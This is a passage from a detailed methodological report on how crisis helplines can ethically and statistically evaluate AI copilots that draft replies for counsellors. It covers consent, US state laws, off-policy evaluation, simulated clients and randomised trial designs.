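According to one Shout volunteer, texters are especially likely to ask newer volunteers whether they are robots. The two groups of counsellors in a study therefore need similar experience, or researchers could mistake a beginner's stiffness for an effect of the copilot.

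### The Koko experiment

In early 2023, the online peer support platform Koko faced a public outcry for having used the language model GPT-3 to help write messages to help-seekers. Neville says Koko did this without the recipients' informed consent. He argues that using AI to make messages more empathetic can leave people feeling disrespected and violated. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, replied on Twitter that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live.

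Even if Morris was right, a peer supporter who chooses to use AI cannot consent for the person who receives the message. People can also know that a feature exists without agreeing to take part in an experiment.

### Whom to tell, and when

Neville describes a "transparency dilemma" in which telling people that AI is being used can reduce their trust, but hiding it risks greater harm if they find out later. In a trial, whether participants are told also determines what the comparison measures.

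| Who receives a notice | What the comparison measures | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the chat | The tool's effect on people who know it may be in use | Everyone can decline |
| Only people whose counsellor has the tool | The combined effect of the tool and the notice | The comparison group may not know about the study |
| Everyone, after the chat | The tool's effect on people who do not know about it | Nobody can decline, and those who leave early may never find out |

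If everyone receives the same notice beforehand, both groups have the same reason to suspect AI. The notice could read: "Our counsellors may use software that suggests wording. A person reads and sends every message." But if the notice puts people off, it will do so equally in both groups, so comparing them will not reveal the effect.

Managers choose between a copilot with a notice and neither, and giving the notice only to people whose counsellor has the copilot comes closer to that choice. Some people may leave when they see the notice. The analysis has to include them, as with clients who drop out of treatment, or a useless copilot could look helpful.

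Telling help-seekers about the AI only after the chat keeps the notice from influencing the conversation. But if a help-seeker asks partway through whether AI is involved, the counsellor must either reveal the study or mislead someone in distress. The results would also be weak evidence about a service that intends to be open about its copilot.

A trial with three groups would avoid much of this trouble. One group gets neither notice nor copilot. Everyone else sees the notice, and the software then randomly assigns their counsellor to work with or without the copilot, so nobody encounters the copilot without having seen the notice. If 60% feel better with neither, 57% with the notice alone and 61% with both, the notice lowers the share who feel better by three percentage points, the copilot raises it by four, and introducing both raises it by one.

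Consent remains difficult because, as Neville points out, people in crisis may be unable to read or fully understand a policy. The notice should be short, and help must not depend on accepting it. Anyone who objects should get a counsellor who works without the copilot, with no extra wait, though researchers should still count them in their original group. The service can explain interviews and access to health records later, when the person is calmer.

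### Two ethics reviews

WCG IRB, a US ethics board, decided that the Indian study by Pham and colleagues did not qualify as human subjects research. The Medical Research Ethics Committee of Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, approved the Dutch trial by Salmi and colleagues.

Pham and colleagues do not give the board's reasons. They studied a copilot that the helpline had already introduced, whereas the Dutch researchers randomly assigned counsellors to work with or without the tool. That may explain the difference, though the two countries also have different rules. The board ruled on the status of the research, so its decision is not evidence that the copilot was safe or that clients had agreed to it.

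The Dutch approval is also a limited precedent. The trial's main outcome was counsellors' confidence, and its ethics statement does not mention what help-seekers were told. Researchers who randomise help-seekers' care and follow them up should expect an ethics committee to ask about consent, privacy and the rules for stopping the trial early.

### What three US states require

If the counsellors are licensed professionals, the law may limit what a service can test. Nevada appears to prohibit a copilot that drafts replies to patients, Illinois may too, and Utah relies on disclosure.

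The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars mental health care providers from using AI in direct patient care. They may use it for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes, but must independently check the accuracy of notes it produces. The ban covers trainees as well as licensed professionals and has no exception for patients who consent. A breach counts as unprofessional conduct.

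Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has applied since August 2025. It lets licensed professionals use AI for administration and for "supplementary support" such as therapy notes, if they take full responsibility. When they use AI for supplementary support in a recorded or transcribed session, they must tell the client in writing that they will use it and why, and obtain consent, which the client can withdraw. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

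The Illinois act does not mention copilots by name, but it seems to prohibit AI-drafted replies to distressed clients, even if a therapist approves them. Professionals may not let AI detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may let it generate treatment recommendations only if they review and approve them. They may also use it for supplementary support, but not for tasks that involve therapeutic communication, which the act defines to include written reassurance and emotional support. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

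The act exempts peer support, which it defines as help from people with lived experience of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use, so a crisis line cannot assume that the exemption covers all its volunteers.

The Utah Legislature (2025) requires people in regulated occupations to disclose prominently when a client is interacting with generative AI in a high-risk way. They must do so in writing before a written exchange, or aloud at the start of a spoken one. High-risk interactions include those involving health data or personalised healthcare advice, according to the National Law Review. The Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025) also requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer to say so if the consumer clearly asks.

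These duties may not extend to a copilot. The law defines generative AI as producing its output "with limited or no human oversight", according to insideARM's *Utah Enacts Law Requiring Generative Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*. A service could argue that its copilot falls outside this definition because counsellors approve every draft, though the argument is weaker if they send many drafts unread. Separate state guidance goes further and advises therapists to obtain informed consent, as CLEAR's *Utah issues guidelines on AI in mental health care* reports.

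## Why stored conversations cannot show the tool's effect

A stored conversation is a static log, a record of a finished exchange in which nobody can react to a changed reply. A helpline with a million such logs could feed them into a copilot and compare its drafts with what the counsellors wrote, without running a trial. This would be quick and would put nobody at risk, but it could not show how the copilot would change the conversations.

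### The replay problem

In the earlier example, the counsellor asked the student whether she was thinking about suicide, and she answered that she sometimes did. Suppose a researcher replays that chat but has the counsellor ask how long she has felt tired instead. Her next message in the log still answers the question about suicide, and everything she wrote in the remaining forty minutes followed from that question, which the counsellor never asks in the replayed version.

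The researcher could judge the changed reply alone, but that gives only an opinion of one message. Continuing through the log and having the copilot draft a reply at each later turn would overstate its performance. It might draft an excellent reply to the student's disclosure, although she might never have disclosed anything if she had received the copilot's earlier question.

Even a randomised study has this problem if it uses stored messages. To test HAILEY, the tool that suggests more empathic wording, Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 peer supporters from TalkLife in 2021 but ran the trial outside the platform for users' safety. They assigned people at random, and the final groups were 139 with HAILEY and 161 without. After brief training in empathy, each person replied to ten posts written between 2012 and 2020. The researchers had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm. No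 help-seeker received the replies, so none could answer them.

HAILEY improved the wording of the replies. Other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups and found the one written with HAILEY more empathic in 46.8% of comparisons and the other more empathic in 37.4%, with the rest tied. On a program that scores expressed empathy from 0 to 6, the HAILEY group averaged 1.77 and the control group 1.48, so the HAILEY group scored about 20% higher. Among people who said they found the replies hard to write, the averages were 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it.

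The analysis is weaker because the researchers left out people who quit before the end. They also treated the 3,000 replies as independent although each person had written ten, which probably overstates the precision. More importantly for a counselling service, they measured only the empathy expressed in the replies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a help-seeker might have perceived it differently, and that the study did not cover long-term outcomes.

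The control group was still essential. The original TalkLife replies to these posts scored only 1.11, so comparing the HAILEY replies with them would have shown an improvement of 59%. More than half of that gain would not have come from HAILEY, because the control group also scored well above the original replies. The researchers attributed the control group's higher scores to the empathy training and to the kind of people who volunteer for such a study.

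### What a careful analysis of logs can estimate

Zhang and colleagues used Crisis Text Line's logs to ask a question that does not require changing any reply. Would texters fare better if the service gave more conversations to counsellors with a particular habit, such as writing long messages? For two counsellors J and K, whose habits are τ<sup>J</sup> and τ<sup>K</sup>, they define the "allocation effect" as

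D(τ<sup>J</sup>, τ<sup>K</sup>) = E[Y | T = τ<sup>J</sup>] − E[Y | T = τ<sup>K</sup>]

T is the counsellor's habit. As before, Y is the outcome and E is the average. The effect is the expected difference in outcome if J rather than K takes a conversation.

Subtracting K's average rating from J's would give the wrong answer if they had different cases:

observed difference = effect of their habits on J's cases + difference between J's cases and K's cases

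The cases differ by time of day. Texters mentioned suicidal thoughts in 28% of conversations at the morning peak and 22% in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 am, 75% of conversations reached a proper close, compared with 68% between noon and 6 pm. A counsellor who worked nights would therefore appear better at keeping texters in the conversation.

To remove this bias, the researchers compared counsellors within the same shift. Counsellors choose when to work, but the service assigns conversations within a shift more or less at random. They counted two conversations as part of the same shift if both took place in the same three-month period, on the same day of the week and in the same six-hour block.

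Another bias arises because counsellors react to texters. Counsellors write "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, and people who say thank you have usually found the conversation helpful. The phrase will correlate with good ratings, but telling counsellors to use it more often would achieve nothing. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in even-numbered conversations and outcomes in odd-numbered ones. A grateful texter in conversation 12 can't improve the rating of conversation 13, so any remaining link between habits and outcomes should come from the counsellor.

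These corrections changed the results considerably. Counsellors with longer conversations had seemed much better at bringing them to a close. Most of that link arose because conversations are short when people leave early, and it disappeared when the researchers separated the conversations. When they also compared within shifts, no significant effect remained. The apparent benefit of positive language also came largely from circumstances, such as texters who were easier to help. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words still looked promising for ratings.

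The researchers then trained a model to predict, from counsellors' habits in their first 40 conversations, which of two counsellors on the same shift would do better in the next 40. It was right 56.6% of the time for ratings and 50.8% for closure, compared with 50% for guessing. They also estimated what would have happened if the predicted best quarter of counsellors had taken every conversation in their shift. Ratings would have been higher in 74% of the 55 shifts they examined, but closure would not have improved significantly. They say this method can help check whether an experiment is worth running but cannot replace it.

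The researchers' assumptions are only approximately true. Crisis Text Line moves clearly suicidal texters up the queue. Experienced counsellors can also take several conversations at once, so one conversation may affect another. The researchers also warn that changing a counsellor's behaviour is harder to study than choosing between counsellors. Long messages, for example, may be a sign of eloquence, in which case telling everyone to write more would not help. A copilot changes what counsellors write, so its effect is harder to study for the same reason.

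### When counsellors choose when to use the tool

Comparing conversations within a shift works when the service assigns them, because it does so before the counsellor has read much. But counsellors open a copilot after reading the messages, and probably more often in hard conversations than in easy ones. Both kinds occur in the same shift, so comparing within shifts does not remove the difference in difficulty.

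Measuring use and outcomes in separate conversations does not help much either. A researcher could measure how often each counsellor uses the copilot in even-numbered chats and compare outcomes in odd-numbered ones. This would show whether frequent users get better results, but if beginners use the copilot more and get lower ratings, a useless copilot will seem harmful. The two sets of chats may also not be independent, because counsellors can learn phrases from the copilot in one chat and use them in the next.

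Counsellors also have more opportunities to open the tool in a long conversation. If the tool has no effect and counsellors open it at random, with a 5% chance at each message, they will open it at least once in 40% of ten-message chats and 87% of forty-message chats. Chats with the tool could therefore be longer on average even if neither the tool nor the difficulty of the case affected their length.

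The same pattern would make a useless tool appear to keep people from leaving early, because those who leave early give the counsellor less time to open it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, properly closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and abandoned ones 20.0. If every chat had the average length for its kind, and 72% closed properly, the closure rate would be 75% in chats where the counsellor opened the tool and 63% in the others.

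An analyst can reduce this error by grouping chats by whether the counsellor used the tool in the first ten messages, and leaving out chats that ended before the tenth message. But the counsellor may have opened the tool early because the first message was alarming. Its use in difficult chats makes the tool look worse, while its use in long chats makes it look better, and the analyst cannot tell from the log which distortion is larger.

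### Reweighting old conversations

Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods for estimating the results of an untried policy from records of a different one. A policy, in this sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The basic method gives more weight to logged conversations that resemble what the new policy would have done and less weight to the others. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight of one record as a product over all its decisions:

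w = ∏<sub>t</sub> π<sub>new</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) ÷ π<sub>old</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the action at step t, s<sub>t</sub> is the situation, and π<sub>old</sub> and π<sub>new</sub> are the probabilities of that action under the old and new policies. The analyst multiplies each outcome by its weight and takes the average. This gives the right answer if there is enough data and the log includes everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

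When conversations are long, collecting enough of them can be impossible. Suppose counsellors ask an open question at half of their turns and the new policy would do so at three-quarters. The ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 for a turn where the logged counsellor asked one and 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 for a turn where the counsellor did not. Multiplying these ratios over 20 turns gives a conversation a weight of 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300, if the counsellor asked an open question at every turn. If the counsellor asked one at only ten turns, the weight is 0.056, so the first conversation counts as much as about 59,000 of the second kind.

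With weights this uneven, 10,000 conversations of 20 turns would give an estimate about as precise as 115 conversations recorded under the new policy. At 40 turns, 10,000 conversations would be equivalent to about one. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) explains that the variances of individual steps multiply. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even with a common variant of the method designed to reduce variance.

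Gottesman and colleagues had this problem with the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained software to learn a treatment policy for choosing doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had received exactly the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

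Never treating anyone was the best policy by one of the estimates, because the untreated patients were less ill and so more of them survived. The same analysis of a crisis line could make it seem that counsellors should never ask about suicide, because conversations without that question mostly concern milder problems.

A copilot adds two difficulties. Logs from before its introduction do not contain its exact drafts, so an analyst would have to group replies into broad types, such as "comforts" or "asks about risk", and treat all replies of one type as equivalent. The analyst would also need to know which drafts counsellors would send, edit or reject, because these decisions shape the replies that help-seekers receive, and the old logs cannot contain them.

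Counsellors also act on impressions that nobody records. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even slight hidden influences can heavily bias the estimate if they affect every decision. For example, if these influences made each ratio 10% too high, the weight of a 20-turn conversation would be 6.7 times its correct value.

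An analyst can instead assume a limit on how strong the hidden influences are and calculate a range of possible effects. If the range is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation without new data that resolve the problem. The range will probably be wide for a copilot that affects dozens of turns in a conversation.

People may do better when their counsellor happens to write what the copilot would have suggested, even if the copilot's suggestions don't help. Gottesman and colleagues found this problem in a medical equivalent. Deaths were least common when the doctor's dose matched the software's recommendation, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the recommendations with random doses or with no treatment at all. It arose largely because doctors gave the highest doses to the sickest patients. A helpline that makes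 this kind of comparison should repeat it with a deliberately bad copilot. If the bad copilot also seems to help, the original result is weak evidence that the real one does.

### Forecasting which replies matter

Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, use models to generate replies that counsellors did not send. They do this to find pivotal moments, when the next reply could strongly affect how a conversation ends. They developed the method on Crisis Text Line conversations, with disengagement (the texter abandoning the chat) as the outcome.

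After each message from the texter, a language model writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send. Another model forecasts the probability of disengagement after each. The score for that moment is the variance of the ten forecasts:

PIV<sub>k</sub> = Var[P(disengagement | u<sub>1</sub> … u<sub>k</sub>, u′<sub>k+1</sub>)]

The messages so far are u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>k</sub>, and u′<sub>k+1</sub> is a possible next reply. If five replies lead to a forecast of 20% and five to a forecast of 60%, the variance of the forecasts is 0.04. If the forecasts are instead 38% and 42%, the variance is 0.0004, a hundred times smaller, because the choice of reply hardly affects the forecast.

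The scores seem to identify moments that counsellors find difficult. Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to answer at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal, although their replies were not significantly longer. One of the researchers judged 20 pairs of moments and agreed with the score on 16. In high-scoring messages, the writer often asked for advice or expressed uncertainty, for example "I don't know what to do right now."

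A helpline could insert a copilot's drafts into old chats and see whether the forecaster predicts a lower risk of disengagement, but it could not check those predictions because the drafts were never sent. The forecaster predicts the outcome correctly in 73% of conversations, compared with about 50% for guessing when half of the conversations end in disengagement. That accuracy applies only to conversations that took place.

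The forecaster also learns associations regardless of their cause. If counsellors tend to send a list of websites when a texter is already losing interest, the forecaster will learn that people often leave after receiving such a list. It will then give a lower score to any draft that contains one, even if the list helps. It may also give a higher score to drafts containing a warm phrase that counsellors mostly use when a conversation is going well.

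In conversations that ended well, counsellors' replies at pivotal moments were more likely to improve the forecast. The researchers measured this improvement after the texter answered, so it partly reflects the texter's own mood. They say their analysis does not establish a causal link, and they call for controlled experiments.

Disengagement is also only one outcome. A low score means the model predicts that the next reply will have little effect on whether the texter stays, not that the texter is safe. One low-scoring message, "I've been planning to do this for at least a week", could well refer to suicide. A service should therefore not use these scores to decide which messages deserve a counsellor's full attention.

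### Replacing the help-seeker with a simulation

A simulated client, usually a language model given a description of a person to play, can respond to a changed reply. The conversation can then continue, which solves the practical side of the replay problem. But researchers studying outcomes need to know what a person would have done, and the simulation only shows what the model would write.

In the most ambitious recent attempt, *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used chatbot histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months. They made 1,584 simulated users by varying each person's tone and knowledge of health. They ran each simulated user through three kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm and anxiety) under three conditions, which gave 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. One condition had no crisis. In the other two, the crisis came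 halfway through, and in one of these the user later returned to it.

An AI assistant with a memory of earlier sessions talked to these users without a counsellor. Premature advice, such as suggesting long-term changes to someone who was still very distressed, made up 7.4% of its advice in conversations about the crisis and 2.3% in matched calmer stretches. Even when the user brought up the crisis again, support that clinicians expected was missing from 31% of the relevant sessions about suicidal thoughts and 67% of those about anxiety. Most often the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps.

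These findings are useful for judging the assistant, but they cannot show whether it helped people recover, because the researchers fixed the chances of recovery in advance. Each time a simulated user returned to the crisis, the software picked a script at random, with a 50% chance of recovery, 20% of stalled progress, 20% of mixed feelings and 10% of hidden distress. These chances would have been the same whether the assistant's advice was perfect or terrible. Min and colleagues say that simulation is much better for auditing what an AI would do than what a person would do, and that they did not measure wellbeing or safety.

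Their simulated users were convincing. Human reviewers judged 87.9% of the simulated messages faithful to the character, almost exactly the same as for the real users' messages. But a simulated client can sound realistic without reacting to the counsellor as a real client would. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,300 real peer-support chats with several sets of simulated ones. They measured how much information the counsellor's behaviour adds about the client's next emotional state, beyond what the client's current state provides. This is written I(X<sub>t</sub>; Y<sub>t+1</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>), where X is the counsellor's strategy or emotion and Y is the client's level of distress. A value of zero means that the counsellor's behaviour adds no information.

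They also tested whether better instructions would help, by generating 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with a more detailed one for each group of measures:

| Measure | Real chats | Original prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who ended in a positive mood | 67.3% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Point in the chat where recovery began | 56% | 26% | 38% |
| Information from the counsellor's strategy | 0.039 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.013 bits |
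| Information from the counsellor's emotion | 0.019 bits | 0.001 bits | 0.002 bits |

The detailed prompt made the overall course of the conversation more like that of real chats, but the simulated clients still responded much less than real ones to what the counsellor had just done. One model wrote both sides of these conversations. Clients also responded only weakly to the counsellor when separate models played the two roles, and detailed prompts helped little in three newer models. These results depend on one set of real chats and on a language model's labels for emotions. Even so, this is a serious problem for evaluating a copilot, because its effect on the help-seeker depends on how that person responds to each reply.

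The choice of simulator can also determine whether a copilot looks ineffective or excellent. Across the simulated datasets that Gong and colleagues examined, the share of clients who ended in a positive mood ranged from 7% to 88%. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated patients may be too cooperative and improve too quickly, which raises the scores of the systems that counsel them.

Simulated clients are also too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in clinical questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people with the same total scores. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people have some symptoms and not others. Tests with such patients would hardly ever reveal that a tool assumes symptoms a person does not have. Giving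 the models real symptom profiles to put into words recovered half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

Simulated clients are more useful when the study measures someone else's behaviour. In the simulated shifts described earlier, researchers count how many planted mistakes real counsellors catch, so the client only has to be believable enough for the counsellor to work normally. A simulator used to predict outcomes would first have to pass a harder test, correctly ranking several tools whose effects researchers had already measured with real help-seekers. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), which tested AI counsellors in conversations about giving up smoking, acknowledges that further studies must show whether its scores predict performance with human clients.

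### What logs are good for

Stored conversations work well for finding errors that don't depend on the help-seeker's next message. For example, a draft with a disconnected phone number is wrong however the person would have answered. In the HAILEY trial, participants flagged 2.88% of 1,939 pieces of feedback as inappropriate or unsafe. Most of the flagged feedback was merely irrelevant, but one piece contained a term related to self-harm and another was offensive. A service can run thousands of old messages through a new copilot and have supervisors look for such errors before any help-seeker encounters them.

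Logs from a live copilot also show how counsellors use it: who asks for drafts, when in a conversation, on which subjects, and whether these patterns change after a software update. Supervisors can combine the logs with a forecasting model to find the parts worth reading. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) starts with crisis conversations that ended badly and traces the outcome back to moments when the counsellor may have struggled. It then looks at similar moments later in the same counsellor's career to see what they had learned to do differently. This is a sensible way to choose training examples, though it does not prove that a particular reply caused a bad ending.

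Logs can also help a service decide what to test. Gottesman and colleagues recommend using them to look for small changes to existing practice, because the data contain too few examples of large ones. For example, if some counsellors already ask about suicide earlier than others, a service could compare their results within shifts. If the results look promising, it could design a copilot that prompts everyone to ask sooner.

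Suppose the service builds ten versions of that copilot. It could replay 1,000 stored chats and discard six versions that give false information or overlook obvious danger. It could then try the other four in simulated shifts and drop two whose mistakes counsellors often miss. Finally, it could compare the remaining two with ordinary practice in live conversations, where help-seekers can respond.

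## How to run a randomised comparison in a live service

Before testing a copilot in live chats, a service has to decide whether to randomise single suggestions, conversations, shifts, counsellors, or each site's start date. This choice determines which effects the trial can detect and how many counsellors it needs.

### What to assign by chance

| What chance decides | What the trial measures | What spoils the comparison |
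|---|---|---|
| Whether a suggestion appears | How one draft changes the next reply | Earlier drafts in the same chat still influence the counsellor |
| Whether the tool is on for a conversation | How the tool affects that help-seeker, given what the counsellor has already learned | Counsellors carry phrases and habits from one chat to the next |
| Whether the tool is on for a shift | How the tool affects everyone the team talks to that day | The same counsellors work other shifts |
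| Which counsellors have the tool | How months of working with the tool affect their help-seekers | Colleagues pass on what they have learned |
| When each site starts | How adopting the tool affects a whole site | Other things change over the same months |

Randomising whole conversations takes the fewest resources of any way to measure how the copilot affects help-seekers. Withholding single drafts at random reveals little about this, because one reply in a long chat rarely determines how the person fares. The software assigns each conversation at random when somebody joins the queue, before a counsellor has read any messages. Every counsellor works both with and without the copilot, so a skilled one improves outcomes in both groups. But if the copilot saves a counsellor five minutes in one of three open chats, they may spend those minutes on a chat without it, and the comparison will then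 understate the benefit.

Randomising shifts avoids this, because everyone on duty works the same way. *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, the plan for a trial on preventing infections after abdominal surgery, randomly assigns each hospital team the care it will give all its patients on a given day. A crisis line could randomise morning, evening and night shifts separately, so that each has enough shifts with and without the tool. However, counsellors who have the tool on Monday may work without it on Tuesday.

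Randomising counsellors lets each settle into one way of working. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a study of clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes and decisions for errors. The groups still influenced each other. One clinician said that better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

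Handovers can also distort the comparison. At Penda, 1,166 visits involved clinicians from both groups, mostly because a shift ended, and the researchers left these visits out. Crisis lines also hand people over, for example from triage to a counsellor at the Dutch helpline. If difficult chats are handed over more often, and the tool affects how often handovers happen, leaving out the chats that were handed over will distort the result. It is safer to count each chat in the group of the first counsellor assigned to it.

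### Why switching the tool on and off hides learning

When chance switches the tool on and off by conversation, the same counsellors handle both kinds of chat. Anything they have learned from the tool, or forgotten because of it, affects both. The table shows three invented services after six months, with the percentage of help-seekers who feel better:

| | Counsellors who never had the tool | Tool off for this chat | Tool on for this chat | On/off difference | Effect of adopting the tool |
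|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing carries over | 60 | 60 | 64 | +4 | +4 |
| Counsellors learn from the drafts | 60 | 63 | 67 | +4 | +7 |
| Counsellors lose unaided skill | 60 | 55 | 59 | +4 | −1 |

The on/off comparison gives four points every time, even at the service where adopting the tool did harm.

This kind of learning occurred in the Nairobi study of AI Consult. At the start, the tool's first check raised a red alert, its most serious warning, in 45% of visits. By the end, this had fallen to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but it stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool were avoiding mistakes before it reacted. If Penda had switched the tool on and off by visit, these clinicians would have improved in both kinds of visit, and comparing the two would not have shown that improvement.

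Google had a similar problem with advertising, because people gradually change how they respond to ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to give both groups the same version after the experiment, so that any remaining difference comes from what they saw before. The other is to add a group that gets the new version only on randomly chosen days. On those days, it sees the same thing as the group that always has the new version, so any difference between the two comes from past exposure. These long-term studies contributed to Google's decision to halve the number of ads on its mobile pages over two years.

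Neither solution transfers easily to a crisis line. Taking the copilot away from everyone after six months would show what had carried over to working without it, but only at the end, and some counsellors might by then depend on it. Counsellors who had the copilot only on occasional days would be clumsy with it, so comparing them with regular users would confuse skill at using the copilot with counselling skills learned from it.

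A better design for a large service would assign some counsellors to work without the copilot for the whole trial. The others would have it in all but a random fifth of their chats. Comparing that fifth with the chats of counsellors who never had the copilot would measure carry-over directly. In the invented services, the comparison would show a gain of three points where counsellors had learned and a loss of five where they had lost skill.

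### Starting one site at a time

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool and gets it at a randomly assigned time, until all the sites have it. This suits a service that has already decided to adopt a copilot but can train only one team at a time. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* adds that these trials are more efficient than ordinary trials that randomise whole sites, because they also compare each site with itself.

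The data collected with the tool come mostly from later months than the data collected without it, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains. The analysis therefore has to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. On the Indian helpline, for example, suspicion of bots was already growing before the service had a copilot.

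The standard analysis adjusts for trends but assumes that the tool has its full effect at once. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, show that this can be badly misleading if the effect grows. The analysis produces a weighted sum of the effects at each stage, and some weights are negative. Their formula gives the following weights for four groups of sites that start one after another over five periods, if half the variation in a site's average results comes from lasting differences between sites:

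| Periods with the tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain, in percentage points (invented) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Weight in the standard analysis | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The estimate is 0.90 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.15 × 6 = −0.5, a loss, even though the copilot never did any harm and brought an average gain of three points. This happens because sites that started early are part of the comparison for sites that start late. If the early sites are still improving, the late sites look worse by comparison.

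Kenny and colleagues address the problem by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure and then averaging. This accounts for counsellors gaining experience after their site starts, but it is not enough if the effect also depends on the date, as it may when a new version of the language model reaches every site on the same day. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, warns that allowing for the wrong kind of change can also reverse the sign of the result. A service should keep the model fixed during the trial if it safely can, and otherwise record the date of every update.

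Studies also need to analyse the first weeks at each site separately. *Appropriate medication use in Dutch terminal care*, the plan for a staggered trial of decision-support software, includes transition periods. Penda had an induction month, during which staff watched clinicians at work and found that AI Consult became much slower with so many people using it. Engineers then cut its average response time to less than three seconds. Without that month, the main results would have been partly due to this fixable fault.

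### Staggered training at US crisis centres

US crisis centres have already run a trial with staggered start dates, though it tested training rather than software. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline was introducing the Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) course across its network. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers randomly assigned 18 centres to three training sessions over two years, with six centres in each. Every centre would receive the training, so only the timing was random.

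*Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) analysed 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 of the centres. The listeners who silently monitored the calls did not know which centre they were hearing or how the counsellor had trained, according to LivingWorks (2016), the company behind ASIST. Callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors were significantly more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call.

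The counsellors' own behaviour changed less. They explored callers' reasons for living more often, but they did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) adds that they were no more likely to show empathy or establish rapport. A study that measured only risk assessment, empathy and rapport would have found that the course made no difference. The same could happen with a copilot, which is a good reason to measure outcomes for help-seekers as well.

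The trial is a useful model for testing a copilot, because counsellors can't unlearn a course and may also keep the habits they pick up from a copilot. But it included only seventeen centres, so chance differences between them matter more than they would if the 1,507 calls were spread over more centres. The listeners rated callers' state from what they heard, and a listener who knew the course might have recognised its questions. LivingWorks says that counsellors did not know anyone was monitoring them. That keeps their behaviour natural, but a service copying the method would have to settle the question of consent first.

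### The Dutch trial

Salmi and colleagues randomised counsellors at the Dutch helpline 113 to work with or without its example-finding tool. When a counsellor asks for help, a language model converts the current chat into numbers that represent its meaning. The program finds the five closest matches among 91,252 stored moments from 3,816 chats, and shows the counsellor's reply from each match with the three messages before it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the suggestions in their own words.

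The researchers planned for 74 counsellors, 37 in each group, who would each complete a short questionnaire after up to ten shifts. Forty signed up in the first month, but 25 of them never returned a questionnaire. The researchers then switched to asking for volunteers at the meetings that open each shift. A manager assigned these volunteers to the two groups in order from a list the researchers had randomised in advance.

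| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up in the first round | 20 | 20 |
| Returned at least one questionnaire | 7 | 8 |
| Joined in the second round | 20 | 13 |
| Counsellors in the analysis | 27 | 21 |
| Questionnaires | 74 | 93 |
| Questionnaires per counsellor | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Average self-efficacy, out of 10 | 7.54 | 7.9 |

The main outcome was self-efficacy, measured by how strongly counsellors agreed that they had been able to handle difficult situations during the shift. The difference was not significant (p = 0.36), meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 36% of the time if the tool had no effect.

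The abstract reports 188 rated shifts, but the results report 167 questionnaires and 188 uses of the tool by counsellors. The abstract probably gives the number of uses by mistake.

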